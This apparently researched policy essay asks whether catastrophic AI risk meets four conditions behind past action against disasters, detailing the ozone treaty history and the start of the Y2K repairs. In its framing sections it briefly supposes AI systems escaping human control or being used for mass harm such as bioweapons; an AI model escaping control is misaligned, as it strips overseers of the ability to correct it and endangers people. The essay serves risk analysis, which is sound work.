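# Does AI risk meet the conditions that made past action against catastrophe succeed? A comparison with ozone protection, Y2K repairs and asteroid surveys

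## What are the four conditions, and how can they be tested?

In the late twentieth century, governments and firms acted against three possible large-scale disasters before they happened. They phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, repaired computers that could not handle the year 2000, and began a systematic search of the sky for asteroids that could hit Earth. Markets, governments and individuals tend to spend too little on preventing rare, very large disasters, a pattern called catastrophe neglect. These three cases may have been exceptions because they shared four features: a vivid signal of danger, a cheap substitute for whatever caused it, a concentrated champion, and a fix that outsiders could verify.

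Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, either by escaping human control or by helping people cause mass harm. If the four conditions explain the earlier successes, a problem that lacks them should draw a weaker response, however serious it is.

### Why neglect is the expected outcome

Much of the neglect comes from free riding, which means enjoying protection without helping to pay for it. Jagers, Harring and colleagues (2019), in *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, describe this as a social dilemma, in which each actor does better by serving its own interest, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had cooperated. Suppose that ten countries can each buy a safety measure that costs the buyer 2 units and is worth 1 unit to every one of the ten. If all ten buy, each pays 2 and receives 10. But whatever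 the others do, a country that doesn't buy saves 2 and loses only 1. Ten self-interested governments therefore buy nothing, and each forgoes a gain of 8. The economist Scott Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, used simple game theory to identify circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe they would all rather avoid.

Rare disasters pose additional difficulties. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, described several in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Future people have the most to lose, but they cannot vote, bargain or buy insurance. The annual chance of a house fire is known from long records to be about 1 in 300, but no comparable record exists for disasters that could cause human extinction. A government that prevents a disaster also has no visible result to point to, as it would if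 it responded to a crisis. *The tragedy of the uncommons*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), adds that societies can learn to manage ordinary shared problems, such as overused fisheries, through repeated experience. A disaster that has never happened offers no such experience, and people judge danger largely by the examples they can recall.

Calling this neglect means that more prevention would be worth its cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for more prevention using the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to other policies, so the judgement does not require unusual concern for the distant future.

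### How each condition should produce action

A vivid signal is an observation or event that makes a danger concrete to non-experts and points to its cause, which creates demand for action. If the ten governments in the example think the disaster is a tenth as likely as it really is, the measure looks worth only 0.1 units to each of them. Even a deal in which everyone buys would seem to return only 1 unit for every 2 spent, so nobody would propose it. A signal that corrects the estimate makes the deal attractive, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to free ride. This fits the view of Jagers and colleagues that making people aware of the harm they do is seldom enough to change their behaviour.

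A cheap substitute provides the benefits of the dangerous activity at little extra cost. Where nobody has to give anything up, a cheap remedy serves the same purpose. If the price of the measure falls from 2 units to half a unit, every country gains by buying it even when no other country does, and the dilemma disappears. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the ozone treaty came close to this situation for the United States, which expected enough benefit at home to justify acting alone. He concluded that the costs and benefits a state expects for itself largely decide whether it joins an agreement. Barrett (2013), a theoretical study of climate catastrophe, is consistent with this. It found that treaties easily coordinate countries when they know exactly where the dangerous threshold lies and avoiding it brings large benefits relative to the cost,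 but that treaties typically fail when the net benefits are lower.

A concentrated champion is a small, identifiable group with the standing, resources and motive to push for action until it happens. Prevention benefits millions of people, few of whom gain enough to lobby for it, while its costs fall immediately on particular firms and budgets. The economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested individuals will not act for their common interest unless their group is small or something compels them. A champion can overcome this problem because it is small and has a strong motive. In the example, a country that values the measure at 3 units buys it for 2 without waiting for others. Concentration can also work against action. Sunstein acknowledges that well-organised private groups may talk a government out of an agreement that would benefit its own country.

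A fix is verifiable if outsiders can check whether it works and whether others have applied it. Being able to check that others have applied it makes their promises credible. While the price stays at 2 units, the ten countries can reach their gain of 8 only by promising one another to buy, and each would profit by secretly breaking its promise. Jagers and colleagues report ample evidence that most people are conditional cooperators, willing to do their share if others do theirs, and that promises are much less likely to be broken when the parties can easily monitor each other. Checking whether the remedy works matters because a minister or company director who cannot tell whether a measure reduces the danger has trouble justifying the expense.

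The conditions depend on one another. Inspection is indispensable when a remedy is expensive, but there is little need for it when the remedy is very cheap, because there is then little reason to cheat. For the same reason, adding four scores into a total would be a mistake, since a strong signal can't make up for a missing remedy.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why governments take up some problems and leave others alone. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises it and later research. Kingdon describes three more or less separate streams of activity in a political system. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government ought to deal with. In the policy stream, analysts and officials develop solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group campaigns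 and changes in public mood. A policy can advance when the streams meet during a brief policy window. Policy entrepreneurs, people who put time and energy into a favoured solution, help bring the streams together.

The four conditions fit this scheme fairly well. A vivid signal feeds the problem stream. Cheap substitutes and verifiable fixes belong mostly to the policy stream, where proposals fare better if they are technically feasible and affordable. A concentrated champion is a policy entrepreneur with staying power. Later researchers divided Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, in which politicians adopt or drop the proposal. Staying power matters because the champion has to work through both.

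Kingdon's framework also explains why a focusing event, a sudden event that puts a problem on the public and political agenda, may achieve nothing. According to Signé, the political scientist Thomas Birkland found that whether such an event opens a policy window depends on how much interest the public already takes in the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. The same should be true of a warning shot, a focusing event that does limited harm but shows that much greater harm is possible.

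The four conditions leave out ordinary politics, such as who wins an election or what else occupies a legislature that year. Depending on its politics, a government could block action on a problem that meets all four conditions or act on one that meets only two. Politics is therefore a rival explanation for any success or failure, and the case histories have to account for it.

### A common standard

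DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics have faulted studies based on Kingdon's framework for failing to define and measure its main concepts consistently. Loosely defined conditions would weaken this comparison just as much, because once people have acted, almost any event looks vivid and almost any remedy looks cheap. The thresholds below are therefore the same for every case.

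| Condition | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid signal | Non-experts can grasp the event or observation, and most relevant experts trace it to the danger in question | The event is striking but experts dispute its cause or its bearing on the larger danger, or the evidence convinces experts and leaves the public unmoved | The case rests on theory, models or forecasts alone |
| Cheap substitute | The main actors can keep nearly all the benefits at a cost low enough that acting pays even if others do not | A substitute covers only some uses, or the cost is bearable only if rivals pay it too | Reducing the danger means giving up a large share of the benefits |
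| Concentrated champion | A small group has standing, resources and motive, and keeps pushing until action follows | The group lacks one of the three, has strong motives pulling the other way, or faces opponents of similar strength | Concern is widespread but no group organises it |
| Verifiable fix | Outsiders can check both that the remedy works and that others have applied it | Outsiders can check only one of these, or can check both only roughly | Outsiders must take the word of those who apply the remedy |

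The table should be applied to what decision-makers knew or could reasonably expect when they committed themselves, not to what happened later. For example, governments sometimes set a limit before the means of meeting it exist so that firms will develop them, a practice called technology forcing. A substitute that appears only after the limit is a result of the decision and cannot have caused it, though a credible prospect of one may have.

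If the four conditions explain past action, then action should be stronger against dangers that meet more of them. Strong action against a danger that met none would count against the explanation, as would inaction on a danger that met all four. Studying only successes cannot settle whether the explanation is right, because neglected dangers might have met the same conditions.

### Measuring mobilization

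Mobilization means money, rules and organised work directed at preventing a disaster. Speeches, summits and newspaper coverage do not count, because a problem can reach the political agenda without prompting any action. Cases can be compared on three measures.

One is money actually spent on prevention, not just promised. Where a remedy is known, spending should be compared with its cost, since a danger with an inexpensive remedy calls for little spending. For AI, the economist Charles Jones has estimated what society should be willing to pay. The Australian Treasury lecture reports that some versions of his model justify spending 1 per cent of GDP every year to reduce existential risk from AI, even with no weight on future generations. In the baseline version, the figure exceeds 8 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the assumed probability of disaster, so they are better used as a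 rough upper benchmark than as a budget.

Binding rules are another measure. A rule is binding if it creates a duty and a consequence for breaking it, such as a fine, a trade restriction or the loss of a licence. Voluntary pledges rank lower, even when many firms or countries sign them.

The remaining measure is the number of years from the first credible warning to action. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) set a precedent by asking experts on a range of environmental and health hazards to date the early warnings and trace how people used or ignored them. The first warning can be hard to date. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, place the first scientifically credible warning about carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1897, while Sunstein cites a paper from 1896 and mentions another from 1827 that sketched the possible contribution of greenhouse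 gases. A workable rule is to count from the year specialists publish both the cause and the serious harm it could do to the year of the first binding rule or funded programme that addresses the main danger. A long interval does not prove neglect, because people may reasonably put off a repair whose deadline is decades away.

### What catastrophic AI risk means

Catastrophic AI risk is the danger that people lose control of AI systems or use them for mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls these dangers misalignment and misuse, and separates them from systemic risks such as mass unemployment, which can arise even if no system misbehaves and nobody intends harm. It calls harms catastrophic if they reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its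 full potential. The comparison with past disasters covers both levels of severity but excludes systemic risks.

Experts disagree about how large the risk is. The Australian Treasury lecture cites estimates by researchers and industry figures that range from zero to 20 per cent or more. It also describes a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, and between 41 and 51 per cent of them put it above 10 per cent. These estimates are informed opinions, whereas the odds of a house fire can be calculated from past fires, and expertise in building AI does not guarantee skill in forecasting its effects. A reader who puts the risk near zero can still ask whether AI meets the four conditions, because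 they predict how strongly societies will respond to a danger, not whether the danger is real.

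## How did the world come to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone?

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 two chemists warned that a family of common industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of these gases, and in 1990 they agreed to end production entirely. Every country has since joined the treaty.

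### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Sunstein recounts that refrigerator makers adopted them because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. Other manufacturers later put them in air conditioners and, above all, in spray cans, where they pushed out the contents. CFCs are safe to handle because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms.

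A chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a single oxygen atom and gives up its own:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can react with another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before a different reaction removes it, so a few parts of chlorine per billion parts of air are enough to thin the ozone layer.

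Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, published this mechanism in 1974. Researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only in 1971, and one estimate that year was that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would cause 7,000 more cases a year. Nobody had yet observed any of the damage that Molina and Rowland predicted.

### The first ban

The warning received wide coverage in the United States, which accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. Producers fought the warning, and an executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was purely speculative. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, an essay on the treaty's history, in 1975 DuPont set two conditions for leaving the business, a worldwide scientific consensus and action by regulators.

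American shoppers were the first to respond to the warning about CFCs, and soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Sunstein attributes this to the harm being easy to picture and the sacrifice hardly inconveniencing people. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann notes in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) that companies could use existing technology to offer roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans filled with butane. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in all but essential uses, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent. This first binding rule came four years after the warning, when the danger was still theoretical. A prediction was enough to prompt action because the substitutes were so cheap.

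The ban did not cover refrigeration or air conditioning, and most European countries did not adopt a similar one. Their governments doubted the science, feared job losses and settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers. Europe soon overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions.

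American interest also faded after Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980. In 1982, members of the US delegation to international talks said they would not have banned CFC aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. In 1983, after William Ruckelshaus took over the EPA, the United States began asking other countries to ban them too. A wider ban would have cost Americans almost nothing, since they already had one at home. The Europeans refused, and the talks stalled.

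### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed the United Nations Environment Programme, used it as a base for negotiating cuts. He favoured a treaty that would start modestly and grow stricter, so that governments could sign before every scientific question was answered.

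Two months after the Vienna Convention, the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, the readings were so low that the team at first suspected its instruments. NASA then found the same thinning in its archived satellite data, where quality-control software had flagged the low values as errors.

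Negotiations became serious in December 1986. The United States proposed a cut of 95 per cent, while the European Community, led by France, Italy and Britain, offered only a freeze. Within the Reagan administration, the EPA favoured deep cuts and the White House budget office was sceptical of them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers settled the argument by finding that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, on either the EPA's or the industry's estimates. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. Meanwhile, Tolba gathered the heads of the main delegations in small private meetings, where they could bargain over a draft text without reading out national positions.

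On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrialised members had to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. From 1992 they had to freeze their use of the three main halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Developing countries could increase their use of these chemicals up to a set level for ten years before making cuts.

### Did the ozone hole produce the treaty?

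The sequence of events suggests, but does not prove, that the discovery of the ozone hole frightened governments into signing. Sunstein quotes the view that the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics" of the negotiations, and Grundmann describes how it changed the way people talked about the problem. Before 1986 they talked about a layer that was gradually thinning, and afterwards about a hole that nobody had expected.

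But when delegates met in Montreal, scientists had not agreed on what caused the hole. The reactions that Molina and Rowland described could not explain so large a loss in one place. Some researchers suspected changes in air circulation, and others suspected chlorine. Chlorine turned out to be the cause. Clouds of ice and acid form in the intense cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their surfaces turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone when sunlight returns in spring. The strongest evidence came from research flights in August and September 1987, but their results came out after the signing.

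The treaty's 50 per cent cut was a compromise between the American and European offers, supported by models in which a cut of that size would keep ozone loss small. The American position was based on the skin cancers expected over several decades. Neither calculation depended on the Antarctic ozone hole. Its discovery probably made the talks more urgent and opposition more awkward, but it did not determine what governments agreed to.

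Its influence on the later tightening is much clearer. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone was declining over much of the world and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Sunstein treats this as a firm finding about causes, but Grundmann says the panel reached no consensus on them. The two accounts are compatible if the hole is considered separately from the worldwide decline, which the panel attributed to CFCs less firmly. In June 1990, governments meeting in London replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. This time the European Community pressed for a clear timetable.

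News of the ozone hole also got through to people who would never read a scientific assessment. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar assumed that most people know little science and have few reasons to learn more. They will take in a new danger only if it connects with something familiar and seems to affect them soon. The ozone hole did both. Ungar argued that it drew on "bridging metaphors" from popular culture, and Vice's *Finding the right metaphor for apocalypse* explains the likeness between the ozone layer and the shields around the spaceship in *Star Trek*. People can understand without any chemistry that a failed shield leaves whoever is behind it exposed. The danger also affected everyday choices such as sunbathing, whereas climate change did not.

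The "hole" is a simplified image of a seasonal thinning in the ozone layer. Scientists draw its edge where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units, as Kovac (2026) explains in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*. That much ozone would form a layer 2.2 millimetres thick if brought down to ground level. Ungar's account explains well why the idea of a hole spread, but it can't fully explain public action, because Americans stopped buying CFC sprays about ten years before anyone had heard of the hole.

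### Were the substitutes ready?

DuPont changed its position in two steps. In 1986 it endorsed an international limit on CFCs, but still maintained that they posed no imminent hazard. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

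*Lessons from Ozone* credits the Montreal Protocol with bringing about the substitutes. By its account, DuPont had called them technically impossible for years, then announced workable ones shortly after the treaty, once regulation had made the old product unmarketable. Sunstein dates the progress earlier, saying that American producers began looking for alternatives in the 1970s under the threat of regulation and that their move towards supporting controls in 1986 apparently followed significant advances. European officials suspected them of secretly developing substitutes.

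Both accounts fit the evidence if we distinguish a chemical that works in a laboratory from a product on sale. Spray cans had ready replacements before 1978. For refrigerators and air conditioners, DuPont knew of promising compounds but had scaled back the research around 1980, when further regulation began to look less likely. The compounds cost more to make than CFCs, so no customer would have chosen them while CFCs remained freely available. In 1986 DuPont estimated that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created the demand. The treaty created that demand, which makes this a case of technology forcing, although the likely substitutes were unusually well known in advance.

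The company's motives are still partly unclear. Sunstein thinks that public relations played a role, since CFCs were not especially profitable, and that American producers expected to beat foreign rivals in the market for replacements. Grundmann stresses that US firms, already bound by the spray-can ban, complained of unfair competition from Europe and wanted the same rules for everyone. Five companies in four countries dominated world production, so one firm's change of position shifted the balance within the industry. ICI, which had opposed controls for years, also came to see a commercial opportunity.

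Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down too.

### Why acting alone already paid

A book by Scott Barrett gives the EPA's estimates of how the treaty would affect the United States, and Sunstein reprints them. Monetary amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars.

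| | No controls | US acts alone | Full treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | none | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the US | none | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | none | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Benefit per dollar spent | none | about 65 | about 170 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Nearly all the benefit came from better health. The EPA expected that, without controls, more than five million additional Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165. A 50 per cent cut in CFCs would reduce that to about 200,000.

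In the earlier example of ten countries, a country that bought the safety measure got back only half of what it spent. By the EPA's figures, each dollar the United States spent on cuts would return $65 to it even if no other country acted. Free riding could still pay if American cuts were worth much less once every other country had cut too. The EPA figures do not show how much less, but the $21 billion cost is about 1.5 per cent of the $1,373 billion benefit, so the cuts would have to lose more than 98 per cent of their value for that to happen.

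The high ratio also makes the conclusion hard to overturn. Sunstein concedes that the EPA may have had an interest in showing that the treaty was worthwhile, and the projections cover more than 150 years. Daniel Magraw, in a comment published with a later edition of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. But even if the EPA had exaggerated the benefits tenfold, the United States, acting alone, would still have gained more than six dollars for every dollar it spent.

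The United States nevertheless had good reason to want a treaty. Its share of world emissions was expected to shrink, so cutting alone would only delay the damage, with ozone loss reaching 49 per cent by 2100 instead of 50. If other countries joined, they would add $2,202 billion in benefits at no further cost to Americans.

The ratio of benefits to costs is lower for the world as a whole. Sunstein adapts a 1997 Canadian study that puts the benefits to 2060 at about $1,130 billion and the costs at $235 billion, a ratio of nearly five to one. The two studies differ in period and method, but the lower ratio shows how free riding could return. If cuts bring the world five dollars for each dollar spent, a country that receives less than a fifth of the benefit of its own cuts loses money by making them alone. Few countries are large enough to receive that much. Some also had less to gain, because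 the skin cancer risk falls mainly on light-skinned people.

### How the treaty brought in everyone else

For those countries, the negotiators combined a penalty with a payment. Barrett explains both in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), a report for the British think tank Policy Exchange. The penalty was a ban on trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and products containing them. A country outside the treaty could not buy CFCs from members or sell members refrigerators filled with CFCs. A few companies in member countries made most of the world's supply, so a country that stayed out lost access to it.

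Members have never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was believable. They had a selfish reason to carry it out, since factories would have moved to any non-member that kept making CFCs for export and undone everyone else's cuts. The OECD described this use of trade restrictions as novel. The restrictions worked partly because CFCs are easy to identify. The drafters also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent, but experts advised that this was not feasible.

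China and India had objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90 per cent of its CFCs. In 1990, the London agreement set up a fund through which rich members pay the "agreed incremental costs" of poorer ones, meaning the extra cost of using substitutes. Barrett counted more than $2.5 billion in contributions by 2009, and *Lessons from Ozone* reports more than $4 billion in spending by 2023. Because the fund covered their costs, poorer countries lost nothing by joining, and the trade ban would have hurt them if they had stayed out. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

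### How scientists caught a violation

Members report each year how much of each controlled chemical they have produced, imported and exported. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its limit by importing chemicals instead of making them. A committee examines the reports and can recommend help or penalties for countries that exceed their limits. This system depends on governments knowing what their factories do and reporting it truthfully.

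Air measurements provide a separate check. Natural processes remove CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, at a known rate of roughly 2 per cent a year. If nobody released any more, its concentration would fall at that rate, so when it falls more slowly, scientists can calculate how much has been added to the air. Some leaks from old foam and refrigerators, but those leaks should gradually shrink.

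In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been declining about half as fast since 2012. Emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although the treaty's members reported almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, then found foam manufacturers in China that admitted using the gas. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan and models of the winds to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the yearly increase, at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 world emissions were back to about their level before the increase.

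Official reports missed the violation entirely, and air measurements revealed it only after several years. Locating it also took some luck, because the measuring stations happened to be downwind. Similar factories in parts of Africa, South America or India might have gone undetected. The episode supports an early critic, Lieberman, who complained in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a paper from a free-market advocacy group, that compliance was inconsistent. It also shows that a large violation was hard to hide for long, and that exposure was enough to stop it. Lieberman's other objections, that the threat had been overstated and the costs were substantial, are weaker. The worldwide costs did run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but the estimated benefits were several times larger.

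### Methyl bromide, where the substitute was in dispute

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers injected into soil to kill pests and weeds before planting. It releases bromine, which destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine does. The treaty's members agreed to control it in 1992, and in 1997 they agreed that industrialised countries should stop using it by 2005.

American growers of strawberries and other crops objected that no alternative worked as well as methyl bromide. The companies that made CFCs were eager to sell the replacements, but replacing methyl bromide would require thousands of farmers to try a mixture of other fumigants and techniques whose results depended on soil, climate and pest. The farmers also feared losing business to competitors abroad. They won an exemption for "critical uses", available where doing without the gas would cause significant market disruption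 and no feasible alternative existed. In 2005, when the phase-out was supposed to be complete, the United States received exemptions equal to about 37 per cent of its 1991 use. Strawberry growers kept their exemption until 2016, and the treaty still allows the gas for treating goods in quarantine.

Growers switched from methyl bromide without most of the feared disruption. The chemical came under the same treaty as CFCs, with the same scientific advisers and reporting rules, so comparing the two shows the effect of the substitute more clearly than most comparisons would. The comparison is imperfect because the public had no image of the damage as simple as the ozone hole, and the farmers had strong political allies. Doubts about the substitute delayed the phase-out by more than a decade but did not prevent it.

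### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates. It also reports that ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. The full text of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2026*, is due at the end of December 2026.

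Recent Antarctic ozone holes have been small. At the 2025 hole's worst, on 29 September, the Antarctic had 36.7 million tonnes less ozone than the threshold that defines a hole, compared with an average of 50.1 million tonnes less between 1990 and 2010. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. One mild year is weak evidence that the treaty is working, because temperatures and winds over Antarctica strongly affect the hole's size. The steady fall in chlorine is better evidence. However, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the means of tracking long-term recovery are disappearing.

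### Scoring the four conditions

The scores depend on the date, since governments knew more in 1990 than in 1987.

| Condition | September 1987, agreement to halve CFCs | June 1990, agreement to end them |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid signal | Partly met: anyone could picture the hole, but scientists still disputed its cause | Met: scientists had traced the hole to CFCs |
| Cheap substitute | Met for the United States, partly met elsewhere: spray cans had replacements, and other uses had good prospects of them | Met: producers were ready to sell replacements, and the fund covered poorer countries' extra costs |
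| Concentrated champion | Met: the US government and Tolba's UN agency pressed until governments signed | Met: DuPont and the European Community now supported a phase-out |
| Verifiable fix | Met: a few firms made most of the supply, and scientists could measure CFCs in the air | Met: members' reports added a further check |

The score for the champion in 1987 is debatable, because European producers and governments strongly opposed the American proposal. They got the proposed cut reduced from 95 per cent to 50 but could not stop it, and American officials held to their position through months of opposition at home and abroad.

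Ordinary politics affected the timing, but it is a less convincing explanation of the result. Reagan's election slowed American policy, and the change of leadership at the EPA helped revive it. Yet his administration, though generally hostile to regulation, promoted one of the strictest environmental treaties yet written, after its own economists had found that the United States would gain even by acting alone.

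## Why were computers repaired before the year 2000?

For decades programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers could not tell 2000 from 1900. During the 1990s, firms and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and correcting this fault, which people called Y2K (K stands for a thousand). Most owners repaired their computers without any law requiring it, whereas the phase-out of CFCs took a treaty. Very little went wrong when the date changed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was always small.

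### How two digits caused errors

A program that stored years as two digits calculated a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. In 1999, it gave someone born in 1950 an age of 99 − 50 = 49. In 2000, it gave 00 − 50 = −50. Loan calculations could fail much earlier. For a loan made in 1995 and due in 2005, such a program calculated a term of 05 − 95 = −90 years instead of ten.

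Loeb's *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), an essay that uses Y2K to think about AI, describes three possible results of the fault. A computer might carry on unaffected, accept an impossible number and spread it through its records, or stop working, and it was almost impossible to predict which would happen. The fault also affected chips inside machinery. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study, gives the example of a pump whose controller measures flow by subtracting one clock reading from another. If the year changed from 1999 to 2000 between the two readings, time would appear to have run backwards.

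Writing years with two digits was sensible in the 1960s, when storage was very expensive and programmers did not expect their work to last until 2000. According to *The Y2K Computer Bug* (1999), the international standards body later chose four digits, but the US Defense Department insisted on two. Suppliers followed the department because the US government was the largest buyer of computers.

### Repairing and testing the dates

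Thomas (2017), who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, describes the main repairs in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* The most reliable was to expand every year to four digits. This was slow and costly because programmers had to do it in all programs and files, and in every other system that exchanged data with them.

The cheaper method, called windowing, left the stored data alone and used a cut-off year to work out the century. With a cut-off of 20, the program treated 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. In 2000, it would therefore correctly calculate the age of someone born in 1950 as 50. Systems that shared data had to use the same cut-off. The repair also eventually expired, because in 2020 this program would read the current year as 1920.

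Changing the code was relatively cheap. Most of the money went on finding the dates among millions of lines of code and testing the repairs. Brown and Campbell report that testing could account for up to half the cost, and that 5 to 10 per cent of repaired and checked software still had defects.

The simplest test was to set a clock forward. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. In 1998 a Swedish utility did the same with a nuclear reactor's computers, which shut the reactor down. Owners could see a failure before it did any harm, then repeat the test after the repair.

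### Early warnings

Loeb traces the first published warning to the computer scientist Robert Bemer, who urged caution about two-digit years in 1971 and wrote in 1979 that programs might fail in 2000. In 1977 Peter de Jager, a new computer operator at IBM, told his manager that a banking system would not work in 2000, and the manager laughed, according to Time.

De Jager reached a wider audience in September 1993 with "Doomsday 2000", an article in the trade magazine *Computerworld*. He compared the computer industry to a driver who sees a crash coming but can no longer avoid it. A few large institutions had already begun repairs. The New York Stock Exchange had finished its repairs by December 1996, after seven years and $30 million. Most organisations had barely started. A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 found that 70 per cent of computing managers were fully aware of the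 problem, but only 15 per cent of senior managers were.

### How the problem reached senior managers

In the United States, political pressure focused first on the banks. Robert Bennett, a Republican senator from Utah, chaired a subcommittee on financial services. In early 1997 he and a colleague asked the bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, how they were preparing. The bank regulators soon issued guidelines for banks and the officials who examine them. In November Bennett introduced a bill to make the SEC require companies to disclose more, and the SEC responded by stepping up its efforts.

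Disclosure worked poorly at first. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* recounts that companies revealed little in March 1998 and that some did not mention Y2K at all. Private conversations suggested that many companies would rather pay a fine than see their share price fall. The SEC issued further guidance and later took action against brokers that failed to report on their preparations.

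In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work and appointed John Koskinen to run it. The council formed more than 20 working groups in which federal agencies and trade associations shared what they had learned. Two months later the Senate voted unanimously to create the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, with Bennett as chairman. The committee had no power to write laws, but it held 35 hearings and sent hundreds of letters. According to the committee's own report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the letters helped to shift responsibility within companies from technical staff to top management.

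Companies were reluctant to share information because they feared they might be sued and have to pay damages if they made a mistaken statement about their products. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited liability for statements made in good faith. The Y2K Act of July 1999 discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged companies to fix problems before going to court, but neither law required anyone to repair computers.

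Britain's Conservative government prompted the creation of Taskforce 2000, a joint public and private body, in 1996. The Labour government elected in 1997 added an agency, Action 2000, whose budget grew from £1 million to £17 million. In 1998 the government also set aside £70 million to help small and medium-sized firms. Meanwhile, most auditors had told their clients that they could not approve a company's accounts without evidence that its critical systems would keep working. Thomas credits this warning with a flurry of repairs.

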